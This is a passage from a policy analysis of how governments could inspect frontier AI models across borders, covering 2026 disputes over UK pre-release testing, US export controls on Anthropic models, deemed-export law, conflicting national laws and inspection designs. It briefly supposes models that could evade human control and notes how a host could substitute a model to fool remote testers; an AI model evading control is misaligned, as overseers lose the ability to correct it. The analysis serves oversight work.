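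A government has some power over foreign developers that sell to its residents, because it can make inspection a condition of doing business, but that power is limited. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked the chatbot but still did not have the information it had requested. An authority trying to halt development could likewise keep a dangerous model off its own market while the developer went on training it abroad.

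### The White House and Britain's testers

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. UK AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the omission could have been one company's decision.

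On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico's account suggests that Anthropic complied. OpenAI declined to comment, and none of these accounts names a model that OpenAI withheld.

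The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared their models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern about a model that can find unknown software flaws. But a senior official told Politico that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the US government and UK AISI both tested its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the policy already existed then, it evidently allowed British testing before release.

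UK AISI stood to lose access to models still in development, as well as an early look at finished ones. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers who first see a model after launch can still find flaws, but customers may already be exposed to them.

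The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied to restore access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Telegraph's account as relayed in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Stronger evidence came on 2 December, when AISI published pre-deployment testing results that covered a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. British access had therefore resumed in practice, though it is unclear whether American agencies still test first.

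The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. An institute that tested a checkpoint every 14 days would have missed two or three tests in that time. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies volunteering has no power over them, and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law would help against a company that preferred not to cooperate, but it would not have settled this dispute, because the US government could have turned its request into an order and left the companies with contradictory legal duties. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further, calling any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years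 "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against such a firm prediction, but access that depends on a minister's lobbying could easily disappear again.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government had already restricted foreign access with a binding order in June. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon then told officials it was worried about jailbreaks, and the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

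The letter threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the order applied worldwide, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.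 The British examiners who had just tested Fable's safeguards would also have needed a licence to query the model again.

Anthropic obeyed but disputed the grounds. It said the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

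A letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export-control statute. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, though he could change the list of approved organisations at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the department had reviewed its security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Because the controls ended a week after the lawsuit began, a court may never rule on whether the order was legal.

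In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). If he is right, one department can cut off every foreign examiner within hours, without consulting the agencies that negotiated their access.

### A foreign inspector under American export law

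American export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An inspector with an American green card would not count as foreign, but a Chinese citizen working for an international agency in Vienna would, and a release to that inspector could count as an export to China.

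The difficult question is what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to model weights probably counts. It doubts that letting them send prompts does, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that a user can train a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions, which is called distillation. The essay compares this with reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is also possible, although the deemed export rules exclude finished programs.

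Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The June letter contradicted those opinions. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubted the department already had that power.

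The table applies these rules to an inspector's work on a model that the United States has placed under export control.

| What the foreign inspector does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sends prompts from abroad | No licence under the older opinions, but the June letter required one |
| Sends prompts from the developer's American office | The same dispute over what counts as a release |
| Opens the weights or source code in the United States | Probably a deemed export |
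| Asks an engineer how the training worked | Possibly a deemed export, because conversation can release technology |
| Takes a copy of the weights home | An export |

An inspector's legal position is weakest when collecting unreleased checkpoints, the evidence that matters most for judging a model's aims. An exception for widely distributed software might protect customers of a model already on sale, but it could hardly cover a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has seen.

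Licences also take time. A 1995 executive order gives agencies up to 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. If inspectors had to wait that long before their first test, the worst-case detection delay in the earlier example would grow from 31 days to 121. An advance licence covering a named institute and its staff would avoid the wait. Lutnick's list of 26 June shows that the department can write such a licence quickly and can reserve the right to remove a name at any time.

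Congress could make the permission harder to withdraw. American export rules already contain exceptions for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar exception for AI inspectors would have to apply even after the department sends a company a letter like the one Anthropic received, because the government is most likely to send one when a model looks dangerous.

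### When two governments give opposite orders

Chinese law creates the same kind of obstacle for foreign authorities. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. A regulator investigating a breach of an AI law could well count as a law-enforcement body, while an expert from a research institute might not.

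China's state-secrets law, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. A developer may not know in advance whether officials would classify its training data or the results of a cyber test. China also restricts exports of some AI technology. It added personalised recommendation systems to its export control list in 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

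Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign institutes can test those models without permission. They cannot examine the checkpoints, training data or more capable models that a company keeps private. China's Data Security Law lets Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data under treaties China has joined, so a treaty on halting development could provide a legal route to access that a foreign statute cannot.

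European demands on American companies are the most likely source of direct conflict, because the European Commission can already require access to weights. Suppose an American developer sells a model in the EU and has trained a more capable version from the same base model. The Commission's AI Office suspects the new version could evade human control and requests its weights. The US Commerce Department then requires a licence for any release of that version to a foreign person.

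If the developer gives European regulators access to the weights without an American export licence, its managers risk prosecution and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. If it refuses access, it risks a European fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €40 billion. It could stop selling in Europe, but it might still be liable for the earlier refusal, and training would continue in the United States.

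The company might offer remote queries as a compromise, which would give the Commission capability scores without evidence from the model's internals. A lenient regulator could reduce the fine for a company that another government had prevented from complying, but would still lack the evidence it needed to decide whether the model was safe. A company with something to hide might welcome a foreign ban on access, or lobby for one.

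Courts cannot reliably secure access to models developed in another country. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure did not take away American courts' power to order it. An American court could therefore order a Chinese developer with assets in the United States to produce records, and China could prosecute the developer for complying.

Governments have occasionally negotiated access to records held in another country. American law requires the US audit regulator to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those auditors work. China refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors still could not be inspected, and in August 2022 the two governments signed an agreement on inspections. More than 30 American inspectors then spent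 nine weeks in Hong Kong reading complete audit papers and interviewing staff.

That threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. A developer building models for its own government, or only for internal research, might have little to lose from exclusion. Audit papers also reveal much less about a country's military strength than a frontier model does.

In a press release about a paper on the June controls, the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee covering inspection would need to bind the host government as well as the developer, because a contract with Anthropic could not have protected UK AISI from the White House's request.

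### Four ways to inspect across a border

National inspection, joint teams, remote testing and an international inspectorate would each require the host country to disclose a different amount.

| Design | What the host must disclose | What it could still conceal | Who has proposed or tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state inspects its own developers and shares findings | Scores, methods and conclusions | Weak tests, omitted checkpoints and whole projects | Scholefield and colleagues' network of institutes comes closest |
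| Joint teams | Models, records and staff at the sites the team visits | Undeclared sites and runs | Scher and colleagues, for American and Chinese inspectors |
| Foreign experts test remotely on the host's machines | Model answers and, if the host agrees, internal readings | Company records, other models and possibly a substituted model | OpenMined builds the tools; Singapore's institute has tested a Google model |
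| International inspectorate | Models, records, staff and computing accounts | Undeclared sites, and evidence that barred inspectors would have found | Yudkowsky and Soares' draft treaty |

Inspection by the host country's own government would be the easiest to start, since secrets would stay in the country and domestic law could compel access. But other governments would have to trust the host government's report on a company that the host country's economy or armed forces might depend on. They could ask for the test questions and raw answers, though a host government that wanted to mislead them could omit the most capable checkpoint from what it shared.

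In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify governments instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulators met common standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national oversight of airlines. Other countries could refuse to trade AI products or specialised chips with countries that failed. Such an audit can detect an underfunded regulator more easily than a competent one that is hiding something.

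On a joint team, the visiting country's inspectors can load a checkpoint themselves, compare its fingerprint with the register, and question an engineer whose answer doesn't match the logs. The host's inspectors can object if the visitors ask about commercial secrets that have nothing to do with danger. Managed access would help settle those disputes.

Inspectors from two rival countries would have trouble agreeing on a halt. Chinese inspectors might exaggerate the danger of an American model to slow a competitor, and American inspectors might do the same in China. Either country could sabotage the other's industry if it could order a halt alone, or block a halt to protect its own industry if both had to agree. One answer is to let either side demand a further test, using questions both approved before seeing the model. A result above an agreed threshold would trigger the halt automatically.

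Reciprocal inspection also depends on political relations. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. An AI treaty would need to specify what happens to training when inspectors lose access. For instance, it could require runs above the threshold to pause until inspectors return.

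Remote testing keeps the weights on the host's machines, and inspectors need no visas. It suits countries that trust each other enough to share results but don't want to share models. The host controls how much the inspectors see, and companies in the same country already differ in how much access they give. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), British researchers tested four American models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

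Remote testers also cannot be sure which model is answering, even if the host sends them a fingerprint of the model. Someone they trust would have to be present when the developer loads the weights, so remote testing between rivals would still require a few people on site. Allies might accept a technician from the host's own institute.

An international inspectorate would reduce the problem of rivals judging each other, because its staff would answer to an organisation and no single government would write its findings. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an authority like the IAEA that could inspect the most capable AI systems and restrict their deployment. The inspectorate could gain experience across countries, which would help it recognise when one developer's records looked unusual. But it would also hold many countries' secrets, so each member would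 worry that some inspectors were spying for another.

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a secret enrichment programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. States responded by giving the agency wider rights to look for undeclared activity. In 2023 Iran used its legal right to reject inspectors and barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. An AI treaty could allow such rejections only for stated reasons and require the country to accept a replacement with the same skills.

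Setting up an international body is slow. After long negotiations, the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force. At the 120-day doubling time used in the earlier examples, AI capability would double about 13 times in that time. Governments that want findings sooner would have to start with national inspectors and let foreign examiners retest some models remotely. The United States and China could add joint teams at a few declared sites, where neither would accept the other's claims, and later transfer those teams to an international body.

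### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have so far limited their cooperation on AI to talks and notifying each other of incidents. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

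A dialogue or an incident channel does not give a government the right to inspect the other country's models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the US government could use the channel to explain that it was an accident and help to stop it, which might prevent a military response. China could also warn American developers about a failure that their own models might repeat. But each government decides what to send, and it can report only what its companies have discovered and told it. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents, and a faster channel to China would not have helped it find the incident sooner.

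The channel would be more useful for a halt decision if both countries agreed on which incidents they must report, set a deadline for reporting them and allowed follow-up questions. They should report a model evading control whether or not anyone was hurt. The country receiving the report could ask for the relevant logs and for details of the model's permissions and the steps taken to contain it. That country would still need inspectors to verify the answers.

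A channel for exchanging information can lead to inspections if governments later attach duties to it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, linked offices for exchanging notices about missile launches. A few months later they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty made on-site inspections possible by giving each side the right to enter the other's missile sites, and the centres began to carry the notices required for those inspections.
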